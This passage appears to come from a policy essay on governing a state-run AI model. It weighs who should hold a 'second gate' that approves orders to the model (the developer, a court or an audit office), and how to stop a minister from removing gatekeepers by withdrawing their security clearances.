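Governments can reasonably object to the developer controlling the second gate. Nobody elected the developer, and its gate could block an order that five officials had properly approved, either through a fault or because the company disliked the policy. The parties could reduce this problem by limiting the developer's gate to checking signatures, with no right to judge the command. The ministry could also give the second gate to a court or the national audit office, which has a better claim to restrain a minister but would have to learn how to run a large model securely.

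On a classified network, the people who run the second gate need security clearances, whichever organisation employs them. If the minister's government can withdraw those clearances, it can remove the people who might refuse. To prevent this, the rules would have to let someone outside the minister's control review any withdrawal before it took effect, at least for the few people with administrator rights to that gate.
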